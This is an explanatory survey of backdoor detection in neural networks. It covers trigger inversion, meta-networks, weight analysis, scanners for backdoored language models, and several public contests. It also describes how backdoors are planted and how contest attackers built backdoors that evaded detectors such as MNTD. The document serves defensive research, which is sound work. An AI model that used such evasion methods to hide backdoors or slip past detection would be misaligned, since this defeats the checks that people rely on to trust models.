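A buyer who can't check the training has to examine the finished model and accept that some backdoors will go undetected. Most published detectors use one of three methods. Trigger inversion searches for an input change that makes the model misbehave, meta-networks learn from labelled examples of clean and backdoored models, and weight analysis looks for statistical traces of a backdoor in the parameters without running the model. Nearly all these detectors scored well in the papers that introduced them, but their inventors usually planted the test backdoors too, and the scores depend heavily on which backdoors they chose.

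### Neural Cleanse

Trigger inversion relies on the trigger being a shortcut to a label. Making a clean classifier read every sign as "speed limit 80" would require altering a large part of each picture, while the sticker alone is enough for a backdoored one. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) searches for the smallest patch that makes the model assign a given label to every picture. It repeats the search for each label, then checks whether one label's patch is suspiciously small.

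The search adjusts two sets of numbers. The pattern Δ holds the colours of the patch. The mask m holds a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel, which sets how far the patch covers the original picture. A picture x with the patch applied becomes

x′ = (1 − m) · x + m · Δ

A pixel with a mask value of 0 keeps its colour, and a pixel with a mask value of 1 takes the patch's colour. For a candidate label y, an optimiser changes m and Δ to minimise

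(error in classifying x′ as y, over a set of clean pictures) + λ × (sum of the mask values)

The error term falls as more pictures receive the label y. The other term penalises large masks. Without it, the search could paste a complete 80 sign over every picture. The number λ sets the balance between the two terms, and Wang and colleagues adjust it during the search so that the patch keeps working on more than 99% of pictures.

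Suppose the road-sign classifier has ten labels (the sizes here are invented). The mask for "speed limit 80" adds up to 21 pixels, and the masks for the other nine labels add up to 58, 61, 64, 67, 69, 71, 74, 76 and 81. The outlier test then runs as follows:

1. The median of the ten sizes is 68.
2. The distances from that median are 47 for "speed limit 80" and 10, 7, 4, 1, 1, 3, 6, 8 and 13 for the others. The median distance is 6.5.
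3. Multiplying by 1.4826, a constant that makes the result comparable to a standard deviation, gives 9.6.
4. Each label's anomaly index is its distance divided by 9.6. "Speed limit 80" scores 4.9, and no other label scores above 1.4.

Wang and colleagues flag any label with an unusually small mask and an index above 2, so they would call this model backdoored and name the right target label. If the attacker had used a bigger sticker, with a mask of 52 pixels, the index would be 1.7 and they would miss the backdoor.

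"Neural Cleanse" reports tests on six backdoored classifiers and a clean version of each. The researchers planted four of the backdoors themselves, in models that read digits, road signs and faces. Their trigger was a white square covering about 1% of the image. The other two were face recognisers from another team, with triggers covering 7%. The anomaly index, the score the method uses to flag backdoors, was above 3 for every backdoored model and below 2 for every clean one.

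In the four models the researchers had backdoored themselves, the recovered patch lay in the same place as the real trigger. In the other two, it appeared elsewhere and was much smaller. One mask added up to 311 pixels, compared with 3,481 for the real trigger. All the recovered patches still worked on more than 97.5% of pictures. The search therefore finds a working trigger, but not necessarily the one the attacker planted.

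The method was less precise at identifying which labels were infected. In a face recogniser whose labels were 1,283 names, it flagged the target and 23 uninfected names. If mask sizes followed a bell curve, about 29 names would fall past the cut-off by chance, although the clean version of this model had none. Wang and colleagues argue that the extra flags are still useful warnings, because the model is easier to fool into giving those names.

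The search is also slow. It took 14.6 seconds per label, or 5.2 hours for the whole model. A shortcut that drops unpromising labels early cut the total to 1.3 hours.

### Bigger triggers and more labels

Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) found in *ABS* that Neural Cleanse's detection rate drops sharply as triggers get larger. On one classifier of small colour photographs, it detected every backdoor whose trigger covered up to 4% of the picture, 40% of those whose trigger covered 6%, and none with larger triggers. Attackers have little reason to keep triggers that small, since nobody sees them until the attack.

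The search can also find a pattern other than the trigger. When the trigger was a yellow rectangle and the target label was "airplane", about 40% of runs produced a pattern resembling a wing, depending on the random starting point. Wings are a real feature of airplanes, so these runs had found a pattern the model learned from ordinary images, not the backdoor.

ABS avoids some of this by starting inside the network. A network consists of many small units, called neurons, each of which passes on a number called its activation. The method works in four steps:

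1. Run the model on a clean picture and pick one neuron.
2. Override that neuron's activation with a range of values and watch the outputs.
3. If one label shoots up whatever the picture shows, treat the neuron as a suspect.
4. Search for an input pattern that activates the suspect neuron, and call the model backdoored if the pattern reliably sends other pictures to that label.

The final step is necessary because an honest neuron that detects wings would also push up "airplane".

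Liu and colleagues tested ABS on 177 backdoored and 144 clean models, covering seven architectures and six datasets. Some of the triggers were photo filters, which change each picture differently and so leave no fixed patch to find. ABS detected over 90% of the backdoored models in most settings, using only one example picture per label. The method assumes that a single neuron can make a model output the target label. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ABS may fail on more advanced attacks that break this assumption, and that testing groups of neurons would greatly enlarge the search.

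A scan for a backdoor that affects only one class, such as stop signs, may have to consider every pair of original and target labels. With 1,283 labels there are about 1.6 million pairs, which would take nine months to scan at 14.6 seconds each. *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization* (2021) reduces this work by borrowing from the "bandit" problem, in which a gambler must work out which of many slot machines pays best. The scanner spends a few optimisation steps on each candidate, then more on those that look promising. According to the paper, the method performed outstandingly on models from the TrojAI contests.

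Scanners that search for triggers faster can still mistake a clean model's natural shortcuts for backdoors. *Complex Backdoor Detection by Symmetric Feature Differencing* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) reports that existing scanners could wrongly flag hundreds of clean models in TrojAI's second to fourth rounds. Its method compares the features behind a recovered trigger with those that naturally distinguish the source and target classes. This removed 78–100% of the false alarms but missed up to 30% more of the backdoors.

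### Searching for a trigger made of words

Trigger inversion on images relies on small steps. An optimiser can darken a pixel slightly, check whether the target label becomes slightly more likely, and continue in that direction if it does. Text can't be changed in such small steps, because no word lies a hundredth of the way from "good" to "table". A language model first looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token, and the optimiser can't work backwards through that lookup to determine which token to try next.

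One workaround is to optimise the embedding itself, but the result usually doesn't correspond to real words. *PICCOLO* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of BERT, a widely used language model whose embeddings have 768 numbers each. Only about 30,000 of the possible embeddings correspond to entries in the model's dictionary. In one classifier backdoored with a single-word trigger, optimisation found an embedding that flipped the labels of all 20 test sentences, but the nearest real word flipped only a quarter of them.

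PICCOLO treats the unknown trigger word as a mixture of words, for example 60% one word, 30% another and 10% a third. The mixture's embedding is a weighted average of the words' embeddings, so the optimiser can shift the percentages gradually. PICCOLO inserts the mixture into a few clean sentences and adjusts the percentages until the model misclassifies the sentences.

The final mixture still isn't a word, and the real trigger may be a phrase of unknown length. Instead of trying to reconstruct the trigger exactly, PICCOLO takes the words with the highest percentages and checks whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. Liu and colleagues argue that backdoored models have this sensitivity to some of their trigger words and clean models don't.

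The PICCOLO team tested its detection method on 3,839 text classifiers, about half of them backdoored. Most triggers were fixed words, phrases or sentences, but some were sentence structures or styles of paraphrase, which have no fixed wording. PICCOLO's AUROC was around 90%, compared with 70% and 53% for two other methods. The method that scored 70% was designed to find adversarial examples, and the PICCOLO team had adapted it to detect backdoors, which weakens the comparison.

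All these models were classifiers, which choose from a short list of labels. A chatbot can produce any text, so a defender trying to invert its trigger also has to guess what the trigger makes it write.

### Learning from labelled models

A defender can avoid guessing by building examples. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, introduced a meta-network method called MNTD, which works as follows:

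1. Train 2,048 clean models and 2,048 backdoored ones for the same task as the suspect model. Each backdoored model gets a random trigger, target label and share of poison.
2. Choose ten inputs, initially random noise, and record every model's outputs on them. A classifier with ten labels gives ten numbers per input, or 100 in total.
3. Train a small classifier to predict from those numbers whether a model is backdoored, and adjust the ten inputs at the same time so that the two kinds of model respond as differently as possible.
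4. Run the suspect model on the ten finished inputs and give its outputs to the classifier.

The defender does not need to see the suspect model's weights. The reference models can be worse than the suspect model, and Xu and colleagues trained theirs on 2% of the original training data. In one test on handwritten digits, preparation took about 14 hours, and checking a model then took less than 3 milliseconds.

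The test set for each kind of attack had 256 backdoored models and 256 clean ones. The AUROC ranged from 89% for film reviews to 99.99% for digits and averaged 97%. It stayed above 92% on models backdoored by methods absent from the reference set, including direct changes to a finished model's weights. It fell to 81–90% when none of the reference models shared the suspect model's architecture. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (2020) used a similar approach and reported scores from 94% to nearly 100% on four image datasets.

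Xu and colleagues also tested their detector against an attacker who knows it completely and trains a backdoored model to fool it, and the attacker always succeeded. The researchers then gave the classifier secret random settings and retrained only the ten inputs, which brought the average AUROC back up to about 89%. Few developers tested their detectors against an attacker who knew this much.

The reference models in that test were quick to train, taking 12 seconds for each digit reader. In *PICCOLO*, Liu and colleagues report that they and a few other TrojAI teams found it hard to train a good meta-network for large language classifiers.

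### Looking for traces in the weights

MNTD classifies a model by its outputs, but a defender who has the weights can examine them directly. Poisoned training examples push the weights towards values that clean data alone would not have produced. A detector can summarise each layer with a few statistics, such as the average, spread and largest value of its weights, and learn from labelled reference models which combinations suggest a backdoor.

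Eigenvalues can reveal changes that an average would hide. A layer multiplies its inputs by a table of weights, the matrix W, and the eigenvalues of WᵀW measure how strongly the layer amplifies different combinations of inputs. Suppose a tiny layer multiplies three inputs separately by 2, 1 and 0.1. Its eigenvalues are the squares of these numbers: 4, 1 and 0.01. The third input is a corner pixel that is always dark in ordinary photographs, so its value is zero. An attacker who uses this pixel as a backdoor trigger might raise the third weight to 3, making the eigenvalues 4, 1 and 9. The model would treat ordinary photographs exactly as before, but the largest eigenvalue would have risen from 4 to 9.

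Another advantage of eigenvalues is that renumbering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change them. Renumbering doesn't change what the model does either, so two equivalent models may have different weights in every position but the same eigenvalues.

A linear detector multiplies each of a model's weights by a coefficient learned from reference models, adds up the results and flags the model if the total passes a cut-off. If models had only two weights, each model would be a point on a plane, and the detector would be a straight line separating the clean models from the backdoored ones. This helps explain why backdoors are easier to detect in models made from the same public model, because their weights correspond and poisoning tends to shift them in similar directions.

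If a linear rule perfectly separates the clean reference models from the backdoored ones, that is little evidence that it can detect backdoors. With millions of weights and a few hundred models, a linear rule can nearly always separate any two groups, even if the labels are random. Only its score on models that were not used to fit it is good evidence that it works.

TrojAI's teams worked on several kinds of weight analysis, including weight statistics, linear methods and networks that learned which features of the weights to use. Reese and colleagues conclude that weight analysis is fast and works best on smaller models when the defender has a reference set, but is much less effective on large, complex models, where the backdoor's trace is lost among the other weights. They describe trigger inversion as slower but arguably the programme's most successful approach, especially as the models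 grew.

They are much more pessimistic about large language models, writing that the number of possible inputs and the subtlety of newer triggers make traditional detection "obsolete and computationally infeasible". Two weeks after the date on that report, Microsoft researchers published a scanner that avoids searching all possible inputs.

### Microsoft's scanner for language models

In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) extract candidate triggers from the model's own output. Language models memorise parts of their training data and sometimes reproduce them. When Bullwinkel and colleagues gave a backdoored model only the formatting that comes just before a user's message, it often produced poisoned examples from its training data, including the trigger. It reproduced these more accurately than the clean examples.

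They also noticed that a trigger changes how a model processes its input. In language models, a mechanism called attention sets how much each token draws on the tokens before it. In a backdoored model, the trigger's tokens draw mainly on each other, and the rest of the prompt draws little on them. The trigger also makes the output more predictable and less like the model's usual answer.

The scanner uses these observations in four steps:

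1. It gives the model the opening formatting and collects 510 outputs, each with different sampling settings.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts fragments that recur in the largest group, a technique borrowed from the study of DNA.
3. It cuts the fragments into pieces of two, five or ten tokens, places each piece before a few ordinary prompts, and scores it on attention, predictability and change of output. It keeps the ten best candidates.
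4. It puts each of the ten before a set of unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. If the answers become nearly identical, it reports a backdoor.

The last step works for backdoors that always produce the same text. For backdoors that produce insecure code, the scanner instead runs a program that looks for security flaws, and flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the rate of flawed code.

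| Planted behaviour | Models | Flagged as backdoored |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating a fixed hostile phrase | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Writing insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| None | 13 | 0 |

The 47 models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters, and Bullwinkel and colleagues had backdoored all but two themselves. The scanner missed five hostile-phrase models. In two of them, the second step discarded the trigger. In the other three, the third step ranked fragments of the hostile phrase, which the model had also memorised, above the trigger.

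The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but 13 clean models are too few to show that the false-alarm rate is low. A scanner that wrongly flags one clean model in ten would still have about a 25% chance of flagging none of the 13. One clean model came close to the cut-off because a phrase about becoming a doctor in biology made its answers unusually similar.

The scanner doesn't need the exact trigger. In the smallest models, a single token of the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time, though fragments were less effective on other models. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) also found that words other than the planted trigger could produce the harmful behaviour. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger. They also say their tests mainly cover fixed triggers, leaving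 triggers that vary or depend on context largely untested.

The scanner can propose candidate triggers without knowing the target behaviour, but its final verdict depends on a measure suited to the kind of harm, so Bullwinkel and colleagues' claim that it assumes "no knowledge of the target behavior" is too strong. A backdoor that made a model give subtly bad medical advice would neither make its answers identical nor add flaws to its code. They reasonably suggest that defenders could design other measures, but a defender would have to think of the harm first. They also weighted the three signals in step 3 differently for the two behaviours.

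The large amount of poisoned data may also have helped. For the hostile phrase, half of about 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, and training on so many near-identical examples encourages memorisation. Nobody has shown that a model would reproduce poisoned text as rare in its training data as the 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments.

### Rival scanners in 2026

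In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) later tested whether they could make a model recite its poisoned training examples. They planted a backdoor that responds to obsessive enthusiasm for Harry Potter, with triggers in about 5% of the training examples. Only one of 512 samples had anything to do with the backdoor. They tested one model and only the leaking step, so the result doesn't give a failure rate for Microsoft's scanner. It does suggest that relying on memorisation may work less well when the trigger is a meaning rather than a fixed string.

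Their own detector doesn't depend on memorisation. They take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to imitate the suspect model's internal activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. These prompts almost certainly don't include the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the backdoor. They then run both models on a larger set of prompts and look for the prompts where the activations differ most. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also stand out, so a defender can get a hint of the trigger without its exact words.

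Haselhorst and colleagues ranked 518 groups of prompts for each suspect model and scored the top ten on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking. Scores across eight backdoored models ranged from 0.30 to 0.80, while random orderings averaged about 0.02 or less. They used the same prompts for every model, so the prompts could not be tailored to one suspect. But they deliberately included a few groups related to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain such prompts. A defender facing a more obscure trigger might have no prompts close to it. The method also produces a list for someone to read rather than an automatic verdict.

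Other researchers start from the backdoor's behaviour and try to find its trigger. Qin, Hua and colleagues assume that the defender already knows what the backdoor does. Their tools search for changes inside the model that produce this behaviour. In toy models, the tools recovered triggers based on meaning, but they failed in more realistic models. *From Poisoned to Aware* uses reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, to train a poisoned model to describe its own trigger.

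### How scores change when someone else runs the test

Neural Cleanse separated all six of its inventors' backdoored models from their clean versions. When Xu and colleagues compared it with MNTD, its AUROC was 92% for small patches on handwritten digits but 54% for similar patches on small colour photographs. It scored 51–52% on backdoors that shift every label to the next one, because it looks for a single label that is unusually easy to reach and these backdoors don't create one.

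The other detectors also performed poorly outside their own papers. In the 2022 contest reported by Mazeika and colleagues, whose organisers had made the backdoors hard to detect, Neural Cleanse scored an AUROC of 73.7%, MNTD 63.4% and ABS 62.9%. Three of MNTD's inventors co-wrote the contest report, so its fall from 97% is unlikely to be the result of misuse by people unfamiliar with the method. ABS had substantially outperformed Neural Cleanse in its inventors' tests but scored lower in the contest.

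Comparisons in a paper that introduces a new method need some caution, even when everyone acts in good faith, because the inventors know how to get the best from their own method and usually have less experience with its rivals. Some rivals were also designed for a different task. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that two of the methods they compared with MNTD were designed to find poisoned data or triggered inputs, and that a direct comparison is unfair to those methods. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that two earlier language-model scanners detected fewer backdoors than originally reported. The earlier claims may have been inflated, the new models may have been harder, or the scanners may have needed different settings.

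Tests run by an outside organiser remove some of these doubts. PICCOLO ranked first in two of TrojAI's rounds, on test models its inventors had not chosen, which is stronger evidence than its lead over an adapted rival. But outside tests can also be flawed. In an earlier TrojAI round, according to *PICCOLO*, the triggers in the training and test models overlapped so much that a detector could do well just by learning what those triggers looked like.

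## Contests on image classifiers

The early public contests on backdoors used image classifiers, which organisers can train by the thousand. Many teams work on the same models, so one team's poor use of a method matters less than it would in a single paper's comparison.

### Student contests at New York University

CSAW, an annual set of student cybersecurity games run from New York University, added a machine-learning contest called HackML in 2019. Two of its organisers, Brendan Dolan-Gavitt and Siddharth Garg, had co-written *BadNets*. According to NYU Tandon's *World's most comprehensive student cybersecurity games announce winners of CSAW 2019* (2019), attackers submitted backdoored networks. The organisers anonymised these and passed them to other teams, who tried to reverse-engineer and "heal" them. In the final, attackers also had to train face recognisers that would misidentify a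 person when someone held a physical prop near the face. These were tested in staged photo shoots at the event.

Yukun Yang and Ximing Qiao of Duke University won the defence prize under the team name DukeCEI. Duke Engineering's *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) says that the teams received 10 images of each of 1,284 people and had to find a trigger hidden in a few of these people's classes. The pair didn't know which classes the attacker had chosen, where the trigger was, or what it looked like. Their software scanned every class and flagged those that gave strong responses. It then located the trigger's region and recovered its likely shape and colours. A person could compare the result with the original picture and see, for example, that two joined ovals in front of the eyes were sunglasses.

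The prize is weak evidence that the software worked well, because neither university's account gives a score and only two of the five finalist teams in CSAW's programme, DukeCEI and one other, entered as defenders. The accounts also conflict on what the task was. Duke Engineering says that neutralising the trigger was outside the contest's scope, and reports Qiao's view that retraining a model to ignore a known trigger should be simple.

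Qiao's own research shows that if a defender retrains a model to ignore one recovered trigger, the original trigger may still work. In *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling*, Qiao, Yang and Li (2019) backdoored a classifier of small colour photographs with a 3-by-3-pixel pattern and repeated trigger inversion from different random starting points. They recovered a continuous range of patterns, many of which worked better than the attacker's. A model backdoored with a checkerboard also responded to the same checkerboard with black and white swapped.

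One defence trains a second network to generate triggers. The training rewards patterns that push the model strongly towards the target label, and it rewards variety so that the network covers the range of such patterns instead of producing only one. The defender then retrains the suspect model on correctly labelled pictures carrying these patterns. Across 51 black-and-white triggers, this cut the attack success rate from 92.3–99.8% to 1.2–5.9%. Retraining on a single recovered pattern left the rate between 2.4% and 51.4%.

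These experiments assumed that the defender knows the trigger's size, and none involved faces or physical props. Duke didn't name the paper's method in its account of the contest software. The two students are the documented link between the paper and the prize, so the win shouldn't count as an independent test of the method.

The 2020 contest dropped the attackers' role. NYU's instructions set three goals, which teams could attempt separately or together: repair a backdoored network, identify triggered images in test data, and decide whether a network has a backdoor. A copy of the contest files that zjzsliyang posted as *CSAW-HackML-2020* includes one network with a sunglasses trigger and another with three triggers (eyebrows, lipstick and sunglasses).

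The organisers planned to test each submission on backdoored networks that the teams had not seen, with slightly different triggers, so a team couldn't win just by retraining the supplied network on clean data. Each team also had to report how its defence performed against an attacker who adapts to it, which few papers of the time did. CSAW's *Rules and Regulations* (2020) lists other criteria, including clean accuracy, attack success rate and how well the defence generalised to other types of attack. The top three student teams would share $2,250. But CSAW's *HackML competition* (2020) lists no winners for that year, and there seems to be no public record of the scores.

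### The Trojan Detection Challenge of 2022

Mazeika and colleagues published far more about the next contest, which they ran at NeurIPS 2022, one of the main machine-learning conferences. They wanted to find out how hard it is to detect backdoors designed to escape detection. The contest's website (Trojan Detection Challenge, 2022) announced a $50,000 prize pool, funded by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Of the 193 teams that joined, 70 made a total of 1,210 submissions.

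The organisers trained 8,000 networks, each of which classified handwritten digits, road signs, or small colour photographs sorted into 10 or 100 classes. The triggers were either patches, as in BadNets, or faint patterns over the whole picture, as in the blended attack. The organisers modified both attacks to make them harder to detect.

| Track | Networks | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 3,000, half of them backdoored | Say which networks have a backdoor |
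| Target label | 2,000, all backdoored | Name the attacker's chosen answer |
| Trigger location | 2,000, all backdoored with patches | Mark the patch's position and shape |
| Evasion | 200 digit readers from each team | Make backdoors that a set of detectors miss |
| Final round | 1,000 digit readers, half of them backdoored | Detect backdoors made with a method from the evasion track |

In the detection track, teams received 1,000 networks labelled as clean or backdoored. Another 1,000 were used for practice and 1,000 for the final test. According to the Trojan Detection Challenge's *Tracks*, teams could submit predictions five times a day for the practice set but only five times in total for the test set.

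Entrants in the detection, target-label and trigger-location tracks were not allowed to train extra networks, because that would have favoured teams with more computing power. The organisers relied on entrants' honesty and checked the winners' code. The rules also banned using accidental clues, such as counters left over from training, but allowed anything that a team could derive from the trained weights. Teams could also look for patterns across the whole test set, for instance by clustering its networks.

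### Near-perfect detection, poor location

The organisers ran Neural Cleanse, MNTD and ABS as baselines. Neural Cleanse, which searches for unusually small patches, was the best of the three in every row below, but the winning teams beat it by a wide margin.

| Track | Measure | Best entrant | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | AUROC | 99.98% (Exness) | 73.7% |
| Target label | Accuracy | 98.6% (HRI) | 55.7% |
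| Trigger location | Intersection over union | 28.4% (HRI) | 6.6% |
| Final round | AUROC | 100% (Di Tang and IUB) | 60.3% |

The detection test had 500 backdoored and 500 clean networks. The Exness team's detector scored an AUROC of 99.98%, which means that it rated the clean network as more likely to be backdoored in about 50 of the 250,000 possible pairs of one clean and one backdoored network. The teams in second and third place scored 99.96% and 99.5%, so the result didn't depend on one exceptional entry.

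Scores for trigger location were much lower, partly because intersection over union (shared area divided by total area covered) is a strict measure. Suppose the true patch is 5 by 5 pixels, and a team predicts a square of the same size, two pixels too far right and one too low. The squares share 3 × 4 = 12 pixels and together cover 25 + 25 − 12 = 38, so the score is 12/38, or 32%. A defender would probably find that prediction useful, and it scores above the winning average. Predicting the whole of a 32-by-32 picture would include every pixel of the patch but score only 25/1,024, about 2%.

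Qiao and colleagues had shown that an inverted trigger can also differ from the attacker's because the model responds to several patterns. Mazeika and colleagues think this mattered less in their contest because they had trained the networks to behave normally on wrong patterns. If they are right, most of the shortfall came from the methods.

Success at detecting backdoors didn't carry over to locating the trigger. Exness won the detection track but scored 11.1% at marking the patch. The PurdueRutgers team came within 0.3 points of HRI by combining two trigger-inversion methods, one of them the K-Arm scanner, which concentrates its computation on promising labels. A detector that only analyses weights can flag a model as suspicious, but it doesn't give the defender a trigger to test, so it is hard to tell a true alarm from a false one.

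### How layer statistics gave the backdoors away

Exness used weight analysis for much of the detection track. The team combined a few summary statistics from every layer into one list per network, then fitted a simple regression to the lists from the labelled networks.

Suppose, for illustration, that a network has six layers and the detector records the mean, spread, minimum and maximum of each layer's weights. Every network then becomes a list of 24 numbers, however many weights it has. The contest supplied 250 labelled networks for each of the four image datasets. That is plenty to fit a rule with 24 coefficients, but far too few to reliably fit one with a coefficient for each of millions of weights.

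*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (Huster, Lin and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the size of a network's weights reveals a backdoor, using image classifiers from TrojAI. Backdoored networks might have larger weights because they must react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier given the size of each block of weights separately was correct on about 64% of unseen models, while the average size of all the weights did no better than chance. The separate sizes therefore carried some information about the backdoor that was lost in the average, though nobody has a good explanation of why they work.

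Mazeika and colleagues report that layer statistics worked well on the digit readers and both kinds of photograph classifier. They do not mention the road-sign networks, which had a different architecture. Exness also used trigger inversion and, like most winning teams, changed methods from one set of networks to another. It achieved its headline score of 99.98% with a collection of methods fitted to the four sets in this contest.

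Huster and colleagues later tried a single method on all four. They used individual weights but first sorted the values in each block, so that the order of the neurons made no difference. For example, sorting makes a block holding 0.2, −0.5 and 0.9 identical to one holding 0.9, 0.2 and −0.5.

| Networks | AUROC, unsorted weights | AUROC, sorted weights |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 54% | 87% |
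| Photographs, 10 classes | 71% | 100% |
| Photographs, 100 classes | 100% | 100% |
| Road signs | 44% | 90% |

The test labels remained secret, so Huster and colleagues held back a tenth of the labelled networks at a time and tested on those. Their scores aren't strictly comparable with the contest's, but they suggest that a unified method can come fairly close. The method generally needed about 50 labelled networks to work well.

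A detector may achieve these results by detecting how the organisers trained a network instead of its backdoor, because the contest's clean and backdoored networks came from different training procedures, and weight statistics could reflect that difference. Another experiment by Huster and colleagues makes this less of a concern. They trained 400 clothing classifiers from scratch, with and without backdoors, and their detector still separated the two kinds when it used sorted weights. It also worked when they fitted it to one type of trigger and tested it on another, with AUROCs from 83% to 100%.

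However, their method failed in a TrojAI round whose test models differed from the training models in their triggers and in other ways. It scored 52%, while an entry based on a form of trigger inversion scored 93%. Trigger inversion tests what a model does, so it depends less on having seen similar models before. A buyer who downloads an unfamiliar network faces conditions more like that round than the 2022 contest.

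### The attackers' turn

In the evasion track, teams were the attackers. Each team built 200 backdoored digit classifiers to the organisers' specifications, with an attack success rate of at least 97%. The organisers then ran three detectors on them, including MNTD, which learns to recognise backdoored models from examples and which they retrained on each team's submissions. A team's score was the highest AUROC that any of the three detectors reached, so lower was better.

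| Backdoors | Highest AUROC of the three detectors |
|---|---|
| Standard attack | 94.1% |
| Organisers' harder version | 73.9% |
| HRI | 54.2% |
| NJUST | 52.6% |
| Di Tang | 49.3% |

This scoring rule was flawed because it kept rewarding teams for pushing the AUROC of two of the detectors below 50%, even though 50% is the best result for an attacker. A detector with an AUROC of 50% does no better than chance, but one with an AUROC of 20% usually gives the backdoored model the lower score, so a defender could reverse its scores and get an AUROC of 80%. Mazeika and colleagues say that the winning entries still beat the organisers' own backdoors after allowing for this.

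The result against MNTD is more striking. Detectors usually have to classify models made by attackers whose methods were not in their training data, but MNTD was trained on the same attacks it was tested on and still did no better than chance. Mazeika and colleagues knew of no earlier case in which attackers had completely evaded it under these conditions.

In the final round, the defenders tried again on a mix of 500 clean digit classifiers and 500 new backdoored ones. The organisers had made the backdoored ones with the method of NJUST, which came second in the evasion track. The three baseline detectors scored between 49.0% and 60.3%. Two teams, IUB and Di Tang, scored 100%. IUB fed each network's parameters directly to a deep classifier designed for time series. Di Tang had also won the evasion track.

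The website had said the final round would use the first-placed attack, and Mazeika and colleagues don't explain why it didn't. The perfect scores therefore don't show that anyone could detect Di Tang's backdoors, which had done best under the flawed rule.

### Who moves last

Mazeika and colleagues see "good news for defenders" in these results. They argue that an attack that defeats existing detectors may still fail against new ones, and that the success of weight-based methods suggests it may be hard to plant a backdoor without having a large effect on the parameters.

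Their first point is correct, but the same contest also supports the reverse, because the side that moved last won both times. Attackers won the evasion track, where they could adapt to fixed detectors, and defenders won the final round, where the attack was fixed. Nobody then asked NJUST to try again with access to IUB's detector, so the contest can't show which side would have won a longer exchange.

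In practice, the order of moves depends on the situation. An attacker who uploads a model can't change the copies people have already downloaded, so the defender has the advantage of being able to scan them later with a better detector. But the attacker can try every published detector before uploading, and people may already be using the model by the time a better detector appears.

Moving last also helps a player only if they know something about the other side's move. Entrants in the detection track knew the types of trigger, had 1,000 labelled networks from the same source as the test networks, and could compare methods on the practice set every day for weeks. A defender facing a new attack has no labelled examples of it and may not know that it exists.

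On paper, the final round was fairer in this respect. According to the website, the organisers planned to supply no training data and have teams run their existing detectors unmodified. If the organisers kept to that plan, perfect detection of an attack absent from the labelled networks is stronger evidence than the 99.98% in the main round. But the rules still let teams analyse the test networks together, which a buyer with one suspicious download can't do. A team that could sort 1,000 networks into two groups would then only have to decide which group was backdoored.

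The contest therefore shows that the modified backdoors left detectable traces in small image classifiers, even when well-known detectors missed them. It gives much less reason to expect any detector to reach 99.98% on a model from an unknown source. The organisers had left out language models because nobody had yet studied hard-to-detect backdoors in them, but turned to them in the 2023 edition.

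### Sixteen backdoors in one network

A contest at SaTML 2024, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, tested whether people could recognise a trigger with the help of software. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a single image classifier with 16 backdoors. The contest concerned interpretability, the study of what a network has learned and how it works. Backdoors suit such a test because the organisers know the right answer, whereas nobody has a complete list of a network's natural faults.

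Entrants knew 12 of the triggers and had to produce, for each one, ten pictures or captions that would help someone else identify it. The organisers showed these to 100 people, who chose the trigger from eight options. Guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, and with 100 people guessing, the share of correct answers would usually fall between about 6% and 19%. In an earlier study with the same network and triggers, people shown the best method's output chose correctly 49% of the time.

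Yun and colleagues, one of the competing teams, beat the 49% record. Success varied greatly with the type of trigger.

| Trigger type | Example | Attack success rate | Could people identify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | A smiley emoji pasted into the picture | 92–98% | Yes, all four, with several methods |
| Natural feature | A fork that appears in the photograph | 31–43% | Yes, all four, with several methods |
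| Style | The whole picture redrawn to look like jellybeans | 82–100% | Still difficult |

The answers in the last column come from both the contest and the earlier study. The style triggers were hard to identify even though they worked on nearly every picture, while people identified the natural features, which worked much less often. So a reliable backdoor isn't necessarily easy to recognise. Casper and colleagues suggest that current tools may be poor at showing styles, that styles may be too hard for untrained people to recognise, or both.

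The eight-option test is also easier than a real inspection because participants knew that there was a trigger and that it was on the list. The test included no clean networks, so the scores don't measure false alarms. Casper and colleagues describe finding backdoors as a basic sanity check for interpretability tools, which seems fair.

In the second part of the contest, entrants had to name the triggers of the other four backdoors without a list of options, using any method they liked. The triggers were again natural features, namely a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries named all four, two named three and one named only the spoon. One entry wrongly guessed "boxing gloves" for a backdoor whose target label was "punching bag", apparently because it found an ordinary association that the network had learned from clean pictures.

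FEUD, an entry from Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute, named three of the four. It has three stages:

1. Optimise a patch until it makes the target label likely, while penalising any resemblance to the target class itself.
2. Use a model that links images and text to describe the patch in words.
3. Give the patch and the description to an image generator, which redraws the patch as something a person can recognise.

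Casper and colleagues judged FEUD's pictures the most realistic in the contest. But an image generator that makes pictures realistic can also produce a convincing object that the network never learned to respond to. FEUD's answer for the carrot trigger was "basket". Another entry, Prototype Generation, avoided such a generator for this reason and optimised the pixels directly. It also identified three of the four secret triggers, but strong natural features of the target class tended to crowd out the triggers in its pictures.

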